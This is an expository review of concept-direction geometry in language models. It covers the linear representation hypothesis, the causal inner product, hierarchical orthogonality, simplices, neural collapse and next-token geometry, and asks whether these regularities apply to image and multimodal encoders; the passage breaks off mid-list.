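# Orthogonal and simplex-shaped concept directions in language models, and whether they appear in image and multimodal encoders

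## Concepts as directions, and the regularities claimed for them

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into a long list of numbers called its *representation*, or embedding. A list of a thousand numbers can be treated as a point in a thousand-dimensional space, and changing one thing about the input moves that point. For many concepts, the point moves in roughly the same direction every time, which researchers call a *concept direction*. They have reported that in language models these directions are at regular angles to each other, in some cases right angles and in others the angles of a triangle or a tetrahedron. But the angle also depends on how researchers estimate the two directions and which coordinates they use, so a regular angle may come from the model or from the measurement.

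### King, queen and the linear representation hypothesis

The standard example comes from Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*. They trained a small language model on 320 million words of broadcast news and examined the vector it learned for each word. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result very close to the vector for "queen", so the step from "man" to "woman" is about the same as the step from "king" to "queen". They tested this kind of regularity on 8,000 grammatical analogy questions, such as "see" is to "saw" as "return" is to what? For each question, they calculated where the answer should lie and chose the word whose vector was closest to that point in direction. With their best vectors, this method answered 39.6% of the questions correctly, compared with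 a small fraction of a percent for guessing.

That is far above chance, but well short of a rule that always holds. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) reports that GloVe, a later set of word vectors, scored 75% on one collection of analogies and under 30% on a larger one.

A modern language model holds two kinds of vector, which Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, write as λ and γ. From the text so far, x, the model computes a context vector λ(x). For every token y in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one) it also stores a fixed *unembedding vector* γ(y). The dot product of the two, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, is the token's score, and the probability of y is proportional to the exponential of that score. Suppose the text is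 about a monarch and the next word is either "king" or "queen". Dividing one probability by the other and taking the logarithm leaves

$$\log \frac{P(\text{queen} \mid x)}{P(\text{king} \mid x)} = \lambda(x) \cdot \big(\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})\big).$$

The difference between two unembedding vectors, γ("queen") − γ("king"), distinguishes a female monarch from a male one. If γ("woman") − γ("man") points the same way, one direction captures the distinction in both pairs, and it is reasonable to call it the male-to-female direction.

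The *linear representation hypothesis* extends this to concepts in general. A 2022 article by Nelson Elhage and colleagues popularised the name and claimed that neural networks represent features of their input as directions. Lee and colleagues count two new papers using the phrase in that year and 447 in 2025. The phrase now covers several claims. The strong form, that every feature a network uses has a direction, looks false, since language models place the days of the week on a circle, for instance. The weak form, that some features have a direction, is almost impossible to disprove, because a counterexample only shows that one feature lacks a direction. Lee and colleagues want researchers to specify the model, layer, concept and test data for each claim, and to state whether the model uses the concept or whether it can only be read from the representation.

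Park and colleagues draw a different distinction, between three meanings of "linear". It can mean that the differences between paired words share a direction, that a linear readout can measure the concept, or that adding a vector changes the concept in the output without changing other concepts. Much of their paper is about how these three meanings are connected.

### Three ways to estimate a direction

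The cleanest estimate of a concept's direction uses *counterfactual pairs*, inputs that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen", or "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". The estimate is the average difference between the two representations over many pairs, so whatever the two inputs share cancels. Some concepts have no such pairs, since no word differs from "dog", for example, only in not meaning an animal. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) had to find another method for these concepts in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*.

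A *mean-difference direction* is the average representation of examples with the concept minus the average of examples without it, so it doesn't require matched pairs. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) points out that on matched pairs it exactly equals the average of the pair differences. On unmatched examples, it also includes any other feature that accompanies the concept in the sample. If the French texts are mostly about men and the English ones mostly about women, the "French" direction will contain part of the "male" direction.

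The remaining common estimate is the weight vector of a *probe*, a linear classifier trained to tell examples with the concept from examples without it. This vector is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. Park and colleagues warn that a probe, too, can pick up a correlation like the one between French and men. A probe can also point away from the mean difference because it uses other coordinates to cancel noise. For example, suppose the first of two coordinates holds the concept plus some noise, and the second holds the same noise alone. The mean difference points along the first coordinate, since the two groups differ only there. The best classifier subtracts the second coordinate from the first to remove the noise, so its weights, (1, −1), point 45 degrees away from the mean difference.

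In real networks the gap can be larger than that. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, trained 150 probes on the internal states of two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The probes predicted whether a state from the model's step-by-step reasoning would produce the right answer when copied into a run where the model must answer immediately. Multiplying a probe's weights by the covariance of the data gives its *activation pattern*, which undoes the noise-cancelling and describes how the data themselves differ. The pattern and the mean difference were nearly identical, with a median cosine of 0.99. The cosine between the weights and the pattern was only 0.30 for Llama and 0.23 for Qwen, or angles of roughly 73 and 77 degrees.

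The same is true of image classifiers. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) added artificial concepts to pictures, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions or extra brightness on X-rays of hands. They compared each picture with and without the addition to find the concept's true direction. At every convolutional layer of the network they examined, the mean difference was closer to this direction, while the probe's weights better separated pictures with the concept from those without it. The two estimators serve different purposes, so two studies that report "the angle between concepts" may have measured different things.

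### Angles and the coordinates behind them

The usual measure of the angle between two vectors is its *cosine*, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for *orthogonal* vectors, which are at right angles, and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Changing the length of either vector doesn't affect the cosine, but stretching the space unevenly can.

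*Whitening* is a linear rescaling after which a chosen set of vectors has the same variance in every direction and no correlation between coordinates. It subtracts the mean from each vector and multiplies the result by the inverse square root of the covariance matrix. For a simplified example, the vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine of 0.8, an angle of 37 degrees. If the data spread three times as widely along the first axis as along the second, dividing the first coordinate by three equalizes the spread. The vectors become (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are orthogonal.

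Infinitely many matrices whiten the same data, but *Optimal whitening and decorrelation* (2015) shows that they differ only by a rotation applied afterwards, which leaves every angle unchanged. The angles do depend on which set of vectors one whitens. Park, Choe and Veitch's *causal inner product* is a way of measuring angles under which concepts that can vary independently of each other are orthogonal. In practice, using it amounts to whitening the unembedding vectors of the whole vocabulary.

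*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) generalizes this point by treating the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they count as the same. If two representations count as the same when they differ only by a rotation, they share the same cosines between directions, because rotations preserve angles. If any invertible linear map is allowed as well, those cosines can change and so depend on the choice of coordinates.

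### The three claimed patterns

The oldest claim is that independent concepts have directions at right angles to each other. Two concepts are independent in this sense if every combination of their values makes sense. Language and sex are independent, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations of English or French with male or female. The changes from English to French and from English to Russian are not independent, because a word cannot undergo both at once.

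Pushing a language model towards a general concept, such as animal, should not change the relative odds of more specific ones, such as mammal and bird. Otherwise, the push was not purely about animals. From this requirement Park and colleagues, in their paper on hierarchies, prove that the animal vector is orthogonal to the difference between the bird and mammal vectors. They also prove that it is orthogonal to the mammal vector minus the animal vector. This second property, that a parent concept's vector is orthogonal to the difference between the child's vector and its own, is called *hierarchical orthogonality*. The mammal and animal vectors themselves are not supposed to be orthogonal. For example, if animal is (2, 0, 0) and mammal is (2, 1, 0), their difference, (0, 1, 0), is orthogonal to animal, but the angle between the two concepts is only 27 degrees.

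Another claimed regularity concerns how sibling concepts are arranged. A *simplex* is the shape spanned by k points in general position, such as a segment for two points, a triangle for three, or a tetrahedron for four. Park and colleagues represent a category such as {mammal, bird, reptile, fish} by the shape whose corners are its members' vectors, and prove that this shape is a simplex for categories they call "natural". This is a weak property on its own, because almost any small set of points in a space with thousands of dimensions forms a simplex. Forming a *regular* simplex, whose edges are all the same length, is a stronger condition.

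In a regular simplex with k corners, the unit vectors from the centre to any two corners have cosine c = −1/(k − 1). This is because all k unit vectors sum to zero, so the squared length of their sum, k + k(k − 1)c, is also zero.

| Members of the category (k) | Cosine between any two | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 180° |
| 3 | −1/2 | 120° |
| 4 | −1/3 | about 109.5° |

With twenty members the angle is down to 93 degrees, which is hard to tell from a right angle in noisy data. The choice of centre matters even more. If we add bird at (2, −0.5, 0.87) and fish at (2, −0.5, −0.87) to the example above, the three classes are 120 degrees apart when measured from animal, but only about 46 degrees apart when measured from the origin. Subtracting the category's average also forces the vectors to sum to zero. If they are equally long, their *average* cosine is then −1/(k − 1) whatever the model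 has learned, so only the evenness of the individual angles can be evidence for a simplex.

### The rival expectation

A more deflationary view is that angles only reflect which concepts occur together in the data. In its simplest form, the *correlation null*, the angle between two directions is the arccosine of the correlation between the concepts' labels, so it is 90 degrees for uncorrelated concepts and 60 degrees for a correlation of 0.5. Both views predict a right angle for unrelated concepts, so finding one there favours neither. Their predictions differ for concepts that could vary freely but are correlated in the data, like French and male in the lopsided sample above. Park and colleagues acknowledge that natural text may well contain such correlations. Their independence assumption concerns words drawn at random from the vocabulary.

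*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) applies a version of this view to hierarchies. For branches of WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific, it predicts from co-occurrence statistics alone how the vectors of word2vec, an older word-embedding method, should be arranged. The axes of greatest variation should separate the large branches, and later axes should separate the finer ones. The paper finds the same layout in large language models and concludes that hierarchical geometry is real but need not arise from exactly orthogonal concept directions.

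### What the angles are good for

Engineers *steer* a model by adding a concept direction to its internal state. Adding a unit vector for one concept shifts the reading along another concept's unit vector by the cosine of the angle between them, so the shift is zero when the two are orthogonal. If the French and male directions are 60 degrees apart, a push towards French also pushes the state half as far towards male. A detector that projects onto the French direction will also respond to maleness in the same proportion. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists orthogonality among the stronger properties a linear representation might have, and adds that in practice it is "rarely perfect".

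Even when a probe can separate two kinds of internal state, steering along a single direction may not change the model's accuracy. Mehrafarin and Konstas's probes separated helpful from unhelpful states in Llama on unseen questions in all 25 tasks. Steering with a direction built separately for each question raised Llama's mean accuracy from 46% to 85%, but steering with the average of those directions over a task left it at 46%.

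### Encoders without a vocabulary

Much of this theory relies on unembedding vectors, which are part of models that predict words. An *encoder*, a network or part of one that turns an input into a representation, may not have them. Supervised image classifiers, which learn from labelled pictures, have the closest equivalent. Their last layer typically holds one weight vector per class, which scores an image much as an unembedding vector scores a context.

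Self-supervised image models such as DINO and MAE (masked autoencoder) learn without labels. DINO learns to give matching outputs for different crops of the same picture, using a slowly updated copy of itself as the target, and MAE learns to fill in hidden patches. Image-text models such as CLIP and SigLIP train an image encoder and a text encoder together, so that a picture and its caption receive similar vectors. CLIP learns to match images and captions by comparing each with the alternatives in the batch, whereas SigLIP learns to classify each image-caption pair separately as matching or not. Both score an image against a caption by the dot product of their vectors, so caption vectors play the role that unembedding vectors play in a language model. MAE has no counterpart to the unembedding, and DINO's output units don't represent predefined concepts. If regular angles come from scoring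 inputs against named outputs, they should be hardest to find in DINO and MAE.

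## Why predicting words should make concepts orthogonal

The argument that scoring named outputs leads a model to represent concepts at right angles comes from two papers on language models by Park and colleagues. The first covers concepts that can vary independently, such as language and sex, and the second extends the argument to hierarchies, in which a broader concept such as animal contains a narrower one such as mammal. Both start from how a language model turns vectors into probabilities, and both have the same difficulty because those probabilities don't determine any angle between concepts.

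### The outputs leave the angles open

A token's score is the dot product of the context vector λ(x) and the token's unembedding vector γ(y). Take any invertible matrix A and any fixed vector β. Replace every γ(y) with Aγ(y) + β, and every λ(x) with A^{-⊤}λ(x), where A^{-⊤} is the transpose of A's inverse. The new score is

$$\lambda(x)^\top A^{-1}\big(A\gamma(y)+\beta\big) = \lambda(x)^\top\gamma(y) + \lambda(x)^\top A^{-1}\beta.$$

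The last term is the same for every token, so it cancels when the scores become probabilities. The model therefore makes the same predictions as before, but the angles between its vectors have changed.

Suppose, in two dimensions, that the step from male to female words is (1, 0) and the step from English to French words is (0, 1). The context vector (2, 3) has dot products 2 and 3 with them. Now let A send (1, 0) to itself and (0, 1) to (1, 1). The context vector becomes (2, 1), and its dot products with the two new steps are still 2 and 3, but the steps are now 45 degrees apart instead of 90. Other choices of A can produce any angle between 0 and 180 degrees.

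The training objective compares only the model's probabilities with the text, so it does not favor any one of these versions, but something else in training might. Park and colleagues were surprised to find that ordinary angles between separable concepts are mostly close to 90 degrees in LLaMA-2, though not in Gemma-2B. They suggest initialization or some implicit regularization as the cause.

A model's next-token probabilities only partly determine its representations. Earlier work by Roeder and colleagues and by Khemakhem and colleagues showed that if two models assign the same probabilities to every next token, their representations can differ only by an invertible linear map, provided that both models have the same number of dimensions and use all of them. A model uses all its dimensions when its context vectors span the whole space and the differences between its unembedding vectors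 do too. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) drops both conditions and proves a weaker match, which covers only the parts of the vectors that affect the dot products.

An invertible linear map keeps parallel vectors parallel. If two models are related by such a map and the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest" in one, the two steps are also parallel in the other. Such a map doesn't generally preserve right angles, so any claim about them needs a further principle for choosing coordinates.

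### Steering one concept without the other

Park and colleagues treat a concept as a variable that depends on the preceding text and influences the next word. They assume that the word reveals the concept's value, so that "king" always counts as male. Two concepts are *causally separable* if an output exists for every combination of their values, as with language and sex. This definition doesn't depend on how often each combination occurs in text.

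They also assume that the differences for all of a concept's word pairs, such as γ("queen") − γ("king"), are positive multiples of one vector, written γ̄_W. This assumption is the linear representation hypothesis, and the derivation does not prove it.

A good steering direction for W, written λ̄_W, should raise the odds of female over male words and leave the odds for every separable concept alone. Adding it to a context changes the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by a positive multiple of λ̄_W·γ̄_W. It changes the log-odds of "roi" over "king" by a positive multiple of λ̄_W·γ̄_Z, where Z is the language. The two requirements therefore come to

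$$\bar\lambda_W\cdot\bar\gamma_W > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \bar\lambda_W\cdot\bar\gamma_Z = 0.$$

This right angle does not depend on the coordinates, because A cancels in any dot product between a context vector and a difference of word vectors. But it is the angle between a steering direction for one concept and a word direction for another, and it does not determine the angle between the two word directions. In the example above, the word directions after the change of coordinates were (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. Even so, steering along (1, −1) changes only the first concept, and steering along (0, 1) changes only the second.

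### The causal inner product

To make the word directions orthogonal as well, Park and colleagues change how they measure angles. Any inner product has the form γ̄ᵀMγ̄′, where M is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive length. They call it a *causal inner product* if γ̄_WᵀMγ̄_Z = 0 for every pair of causally separable concepts. Separable concepts are therefore orthogonal by definition, and the theorems concern the consequences.

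Multiplying a word direction by M therefore gives the matching steering direction. The vector Mγ̄_W has a positive dot product with γ̄_W and a zero dot product with every separable γ̄_Z, which are the two requirements for λ̄_W. If there are enough separable concepts to span the space, only one direction meets both requirements. In the example, the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2) makes the two word directions orthogonal, and multiplying it by (1, 0) gives (1, −1), the steering direction found above. This is useful in practice because steering directions can be computed from pairs of words, which are much easier to collect than pairs of sentences that differ in exactly one concept.

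Solving for M directly would take good estimates of thousands of concept directions, so Park and colleagues instead make an assumption about the vocabulary. If we draw a token uniformly at random, learning that it is French should reveal almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Formally, they assume that the readings λ̄_W·γ and λ̄_Z·γ are independent across the vocabulary when the concepts W and Z are separable, although the proof only requires them to be uncorrelated.

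Now take d mutually separable concepts that span the d-dimensional space, scale each to unit length under M, and make them the columns of a matrix G. Orthogonality gives GᵀMG = I, so M = (GGᵀ)⁻¹. The steering directions are the columns of MG. Because their readings are uncorrelated, (MG)ᵀCov(γ)(MG) is a diagonal matrix, which the paper writes as D⁻¹. Substituting for M gives

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma) = G D^{-1} G^\top \qquad\text{and hence}\qquad G^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\, G = D.$$

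Since D is diagonal, all d concepts are orthogonal under the inner product defined by the inverse covariance of the unembedding vectors. Park and colleagues set D to the identity matrix, which gives M = Cov(γ)⁻¹. Measuring angles with this M is the same as whitening the unembedding vectors and then measuring ordinary angles.

They acknowledge that they have no principle for this last choice, which amounts to assuming that every concept, at unit length, varies equally across the vocabulary. The d concepts remain at right angles to one another whatever D is, but other angles may change. For example, if the entries of D for two of the concepts are really 4 and 1, the sum and the difference of their unit vectors are orthogonal under the true M but have a cosine of 0.6 under Cov(γ)⁻¹. So even if we accept the theory, an exact angle of 120 or 109.5 degrees between the members of a category is less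 secure than a right angle between two separable concepts.

### What a near-zero cosine can test

Park and colleagues examined 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, whose representations have 4,096 dimensions. If the 27 directions are linearly independent, some inner product matrix M makes them all orthogonal, whether or not the concepts are separable. The existence of a causal inner product for a few dozen concepts is therefore no evidence that they are separable.

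The estimated version has no such freedom, because it is computed from the covariance of 32,000 unembedding vectors without any information about which words are French or female. This one matrix need not make French and female orthogonal, so the finding that most of the 27 concepts are nearly orthogonal under it is an empirical result. Its strength is unclear, since random directions in thousands of dimensions are also nearly orthogonal.

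The estimated causal inner product of two concepts W and Z is also the covariance between their readings across the vocabulary. With λ̄_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄_W, both equal γ̄_WᵀCov(γ)⁻¹γ̄_Z. Dividing by the lengths gives the "causal" cosine, which is therefore the correlation between the two sets of readings. Park and colleagues plot these readings to check their assumption and find no correlation for separable concepts. The plot isn't separate support for the assumption, because the correlation it shows is equal to the cosine.

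This makes the causal inner product more similar to the correlation null than it first appears. But its correlation is between continuous readings rather than labels, and it counts every token once, however rare the token is in text. A corpus in which French texts are mostly about men would change the angle between the language and gender directions only if it also changed the unembedding vectors.

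### Giving "animal" a length

Word pairs can't define "animal", so Park and colleagues use sets of tokens. A concept is *subordinate* to another if its tokens are a subset of the other's. For example, mammal is subordinate to animal. A contrast can also be subordinate to a concept. The contrast between "dog" and "cat" is subordinate to mammal, but the contrast between "dog" and "eagle" is subordinate only to animal. Park and colleagues work in whitened coordinates, where word vectors, now written g(y), and context vectors share one space.

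The steering requirement now covers contrasts between subordinate concepts as well as separable concepts, so steering towards animal must not change the odds of mammal versus bird. The requirement applies only from parent to child. Steering towards mammal must raise the probability of animal, because every mammal word is an animal word.

Let u be the animal direction with length 1. Adding it changes the log-odds of "dog" over "cat" by u·(g(dog) − g(cat)). This change must be zero because both are animals. The same holds for any two animal tokens, so they all have the same dot product with u. Tokens outside the category, such as "sandwich" and "France", also share a single dot product with u. Park and colleagues choose the origin so that this second value is 0, and call the value for the animals b. The animal *vector* is u stretched to length b. Because concept vectors have a length as well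 as a direction, subtracting one from another makes sense.

Exact vectors of this kind almost certainly don't exist in real models. "Cat", "dog" and every other animal token would need exactly the same value, b, along the animal direction. Gemma-2B has 256,000 tokens and 2,048 dimensions, so a single direction would have to satisfy far more equalities than it has coordinates. Park and colleagues expect training to produce only an approximation, with the animal tokens' values scattered narrowly around b. Their proofs assume that exact vectors exist.

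### From animal to mammal and bird

The table gives the dot product of each vector with three kinds of token, where a and m are the lengths of the animal and mammal vectors.

| Token | Animal | Mammal | Mammal minus animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammal ("dog") | a² | m² | m² − a² |
| Other animal ("eagle") | a² | 0 | −a² |
| Not an animal ("sandwich") | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the difference in the last column raises the odds of mammals over other animals. It does not change the odds of "dog" over "cat", or those between any other two tokens in the same row. The difference is therefore the steering direction for the contrast between mammals and other animals. This contrast is subordinate to animal, so adding the animal vector must not change it. Park and colleagues conclude that the animal vector is orthogonal to mammal minus animal.

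The steering requirement alone does not guarantee orthogonality, as an example with three tokens shows. In this example, "sandwich" is at (0, 0), "dog" at (2, 1) and "eagle" at (2, −1). The animal vector (2, 0) has dot product 4 with both animals and 0 with "sandwich". The mammal vector (0.8, 1.6) has dot product 3.2 with "dog" and 0 with the other two. Both vectors meet the requirement. But mammal minus animal is (−1.2, 1.6), which is at an angle of 127 degrees to the animal vector (cosine −0.6).

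The missing step is the inner product. Halving the first coordinate puts "dog" at (1, 1) and "eagle" at (1, −1). The animal vector is now (1, 0), the mammal vector is (1, 1), and their difference, (0, 1), is orthogonal to animal. Whitening produces almost the same proportions if the vocabulary is large and nearly all the other tokens lie where "sandwich" does. For this step, Park and colleagues cite "the property of the causal inner product" in their proof. But the first paper defined that property only for separable concepts, and animal and mammal are not separable, since no word is a mammal without being an animal. Hierarchical orthogonality therefore depends on the further assumption that the definition extends to subordinate concepts.

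The example also gives a reason to be cautious about the result, because the right angle appears whatever the two words mean, as long as one set of tokens contains the other. Park and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix, where they derive a nearly right angle for nested sets of random vectors.

Once the first right angle is in place, the others follow quickly:

- Both bird minus animal and mammal minus animal are orthogonal to animal, so the difference between them, bird minus mammal, is too.
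- Birds and mammals are both outside the plants, so the plant vector is orthogonal to bird minus mammal as well. Animal minus plant is therefore orthogonal to bird minus mammal.
- In a chain such as animal, mammal and dog, mammal minus animal is orthogonal to dog minus mammal.

The chain result follows from the Pythagorean theorem. Because animal is orthogonal to mammal minus animal, the squared length of mammal minus animal is |mammal|² − |animal|². Likewise, the squared length of dog minus mammal is |dog|² − |mammal|². These add up to |dog|² − |animal|², the squared length of dog minus animal, so the triangle formed by animal, mammal and dog has a right angle at mammal. The same equations imply that vectors get longer as concepts get more specific, which researchers could check without measuring angles between concepts.

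None of these results determines the angle between sibling concepts. Park and colleagues expect the bird and mammal vectors to have a substantial cosine similarity, since both contain the animal vector. But in the three-token example, the mammal vector (1, 1) is orthogonal to the bird vector (1, −1), and all the right angles that the hierarchy requires still hold.

### From simplex to polytope

In the first version of their paper on hierarchies, Park and colleagues stated in the abstract that simple categorical concepts are simplices, and presented this as one of their main theorems. In the later version, they describe categories more generally as polytopes and give the simplex result as a proposition in an appendix.

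A polytope is the region enclosed by a finite set of corner points, here the members' vectors. Any finite list of concepts therefore forms one by definition, even {dog, sandwich, running}, which the paper gives as an example of an unnatural category. The substantive prediction is that, in the subspace spanned by the differences between the members' vectors, all mammal tokens land on one point, all bird tokens on another, and all tokens outside the category on zero.

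For a simplex, Park and colleagues require mutually exclusive categories and a model that can produce every probability distribution over them. Some context vector must therefore yield any given split of probability between mammal, bird and fish, although a softmax can only approach a probability of zero. If the three category vectors lay on one line, moving the context vector along it could not make fish more likely without also changing the odds of mammal over bird. If they form a triangle, moving it towards fish, perpendicular to the side joining mammal and bird, makes fish more likely and leaves those odds unchanged. By the same reasoning, k categories need k − 1 dimensions.

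The proof shows only that the corners are in general position, so neither paper predicts the cosine of −1/(k − 1) found in a regular simplex.

### Odds are not probabilities

Both derivations constrain the odds of one word, or group of words, over another. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), three of whom worked on the first derivation, later argued in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* that this is too weak. In their example, steering the context "He is my" from male to female should move probability from "father" to "mother" and leave "friend" alone. But "friend" can take probability from both words even if the odds within every other concept's word pairs stay the same.

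They propose to measure the distance between two context vectors by how much the output probabilities differ. For small steps, this replaces Cov(γ) with Cov[γ | λ], the covariance of the unembedding vectors with each token weighted by its current probability. The two matrices are equal at λ = 0, where every token is equally likely, but hardly any real text would produce that state. After a text that can continue only with "father" or "uncle", the weighted covariance has almost no variance along the direction from "father" to "mother".

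The angle between two steering directions changes with the text because the weighted covariance does. Park and colleagues conclude that a flat geometry, with one fixed way of measuring angles, can't fully capture how a softmax model represents meaning. A right angle under the causal inner product is still meaningful, but it guarantees less about the model's behaviour than the word "causal" implies.

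### What an encoder without a vocabulary lacks

The derivation depends on unembedding vectors for named concepts, which DINO and MAE don't have. It uses pairs of words to define concepts, the probabilities of words to define what it means to steer one concept without changing another, and the covariance of the vocabulary's unembedding vectors to define the inner product. Without these vectors, the theory has no preferred way to measure angles between concepts, so it doesn't predict what those angles will be in DINO or MAE.

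Researchers can still whiten image representations with the covariance of the images themselves, but they must then assume that concepts are unrelated across images instead of across a list of distinct words. Cows and grass are much less likely to be unrelated across photographs than French and female are across words, and whitening would build any correlation between cows and grass into the angles between concept directions.

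A supervised classifier has a vector for each class, but usually too few for their covariance matrix to be invertible. The covariance matrix of ten class vectors has rank at most nine, so it has no inverse in a space of several hundred dimensions. The class list may also contain no pairs that differ in only one attribute.

CLIP is closer to a language model in that Park and colleagues can treat a caption's vector as the context and a set of image vectors as the vocabulary. A picture of a dog with a bicycle and one of a cat with a bicycle then form a counterfactual pair, though a picture of a dog and a cat together has no such counterpart. Researchers can also swap the roles and score an image against a set of captions. In both cases they choose the set, and a different set gives a different covariance and different angles between concept directions.

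The same limit applies inside language models. Park and colleagues note that their whitening works only for the final layer, and they leave the geometry of the inner layers as an open question. An image encoder on its own has a similar problem. If the next part of the network begins with a linear map, that map can absorb the inverse of any A, and we have no fixed list of output vectors to recover the right coordinates from.

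## Theories that apply to any encoder

Some theories, unlike Park and colleagues' derivations, need only a linear readout and no vocabulary. A linear readout is a set of weight vectors whose dot products with a representation give the scores for a set of labels. Researchers can train one on any encoder, including DINO and MAE. The theories predict different angles between concept directions because they make different assumptions about how well the readout works and how training finds it.

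### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 image classifiers on seven standard datasets, with the same number of images in every class. They continued long after the networks labelled almost every training image correctly, so that the loss approached zero. During this phase, they saw four changes in the last layer before the class scores:

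- The representations of all training images in a class converged on a single point, the class mean.
- Measured from the average of all images, the C class means became equally long, and the cosine between any two approached −1/(C − 1), as in a regular simplex.
- The weight vector for each class came to point the same way as its class mean.
- The network came to choose whichever class had the nearest mean.

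They named this *neural collapse*. Subtracting the overall average already fixes the mean cosine, so the evidence for a simplex is that the individual cosines all converged to the same value.

A short calculation shows why balanced classes and a low loss lead to a simplex. Suppose the network is flexible enough to put all images of class c at any point h_c. Let w_c be the weight vector for that class, and limit the total squared length of the points and of the weight vectors. (Papyan and colleagues' training included a small penalty on large weights, which plays roughly this role.) The margin of class c over class c′ is (w_c − w_c′)·h_c. Averaged over all pairs of classes, it equals

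$$\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_c w_c\cdot(h_c-\bar h),$$

where h̄ is the average of the points. This is largest when h̄ is zero and every w_c is the same positive multiple of h_c. For a given average margin, the loss is lowest when all the margins are equal, because a shortfall in one costs more than an equal surplus in another saves. Each point must then have the same dot product with all the others. Since the points sum to zero, that dot product is −|h_c|²/(C − 1). The lengths also come out equal, so the points form a regular simplex.

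This calculation doesn't depend on what the images show. "Dog" is as far from "cat" as from "truck", and randomly assigned classes would give the same simplex if the network could memorize them. A regular simplex also satisfies hierarchical orthogonality for any grouping of its corners. If we invent a parent for dog, truck and teacup by averaging their class means, all three have the same dot product with that average, so the difference between each child and the parent is orthogonal to the parent. This orthogonality is therefore not evidence that a fully collapsed classifier has learned a hierarchy.

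It is unclear how many networks reach this state. Papyan and colleagues trained for 300 or 350 passes through the data without randomly altering the images, which makes an exact fit easier. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* concludes that measurements of feature layers in deep networks do not support full collapse.

### Unequal classes and next words

This argument's symmetry does not hold in language modelling, because some words appear in many more contexts than others and most contexts have several possible continuations. Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024) extended the theory to this case in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*. They build a matrix S with a row for each word and a column for each distinct context. An entry is 1 if the word ever follows that context in the training text and 0 otherwise. They again let the context vectors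 take any position, and they assume that the space has at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has words.

As the loss approaches its minimum, the scores split into two parts. One part stays finite and sets the odds among the words that follow a context. The other grows without limit, separates those words from the rest, and depends only on S. The growing part eventually determines the angles, so they come to depend on whether a word ever follows a context, not on how often. In the most symmetric case, where every possible set of k words follows exactly one context, the word vectors form a regular simplex, and neural collapse is this case with k = 1.

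For less symmetric data, Zhao and colleagues subtract each column's average from S, giving S̃, and use it to predict the angles. When S̃ solves their optimization problem exactly, the dot products between the word vectors (the rows of W) are

$$WW^\top \propto (\tilde S\tilde S^\top)^{1/2}.$$

Words that share many contexts therefore tend to have smaller angles between them. The angles in a small transformer resembled the predictions, but that model had only 128 dimensions and a vocabulary of 104 words. LLaMA-2 has far more tokens than dimensions, so the assumption doesn't hold for it.

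The same formula applies to an image classifier with unequal classes, because we can treat each image as a context with one correct "word". With four equal classes, every angle between class means would be 109.5 degrees. If two of the classes each have seven times as many images as each of the others, the theory gives the following angles, with the class means measured from their common average.

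| | Between the two large classes | Between the two small classes |
|---|---|---|
| Weight vectors | 117° | 90° |
| Class means | 102° | 127° |

The weight vectors for the small classes are exactly 90 degrees apart only because the ratio is seven to one. At a hundred to one, they are 56 degrees apart. The weight vectors and class means also no longer point in the same directions, so a researcher would get different answers depending on which they used.

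In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) look for concepts in the same matrix, S̃. They use singular value decomposition to break it into components, ordered by how much of the matrix each one explains. For sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]", the first component separates animals from plants, and the second separates mammals from other animals. Each component corresponds to a direction in the representation. These directions are orthogonal, but singular value decomposition always gives orthogonal components, whether or not they mean anything. In datasets drawn from children's stories and Wikipedia, most individual components had no clear meaning, and Zhao and Thrampoulidis had to combine the signs of five to seven of them to find groups such as past-tense verbs.

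The theory also predicts the order of learning. With a squared-error loss and small initial weights, a model learns each component after a time inversely proportional to its singular value. Broad distinctions have larger singular values, so the model learns them first. A two-layer transformer trained with the usual loss separated animals from plants within 20 passes through the data and learned finer categories, such as "lives in water", between passes 40 and 200. If training stops early, the angles between concept directions may therefore differ from those in a fully trained model.

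### From generalization to right angles

Classes and next words are single labels, but an image also has attributes, such as colour and shape, that can occur in any combination. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, ask what an encoder must look like if a readout can learn such attributes from a few combinations and recognize them in all the others. They consider k concepts and one image for every combination of values. The encoder is fixed, and gradient descent trains a linear readout for each concept on a permitted subset of the combinations. They impose three conditions:

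- *Divisibility*: for every combination of values, some region of the representation space receives exactly those labels.
- *Transferability*: readouts trained on any permitted subset classify every combination correctly. This implies divisibility.
- *Stability*: readouts trained on any two permitted subsets give the same probabilities for every image.

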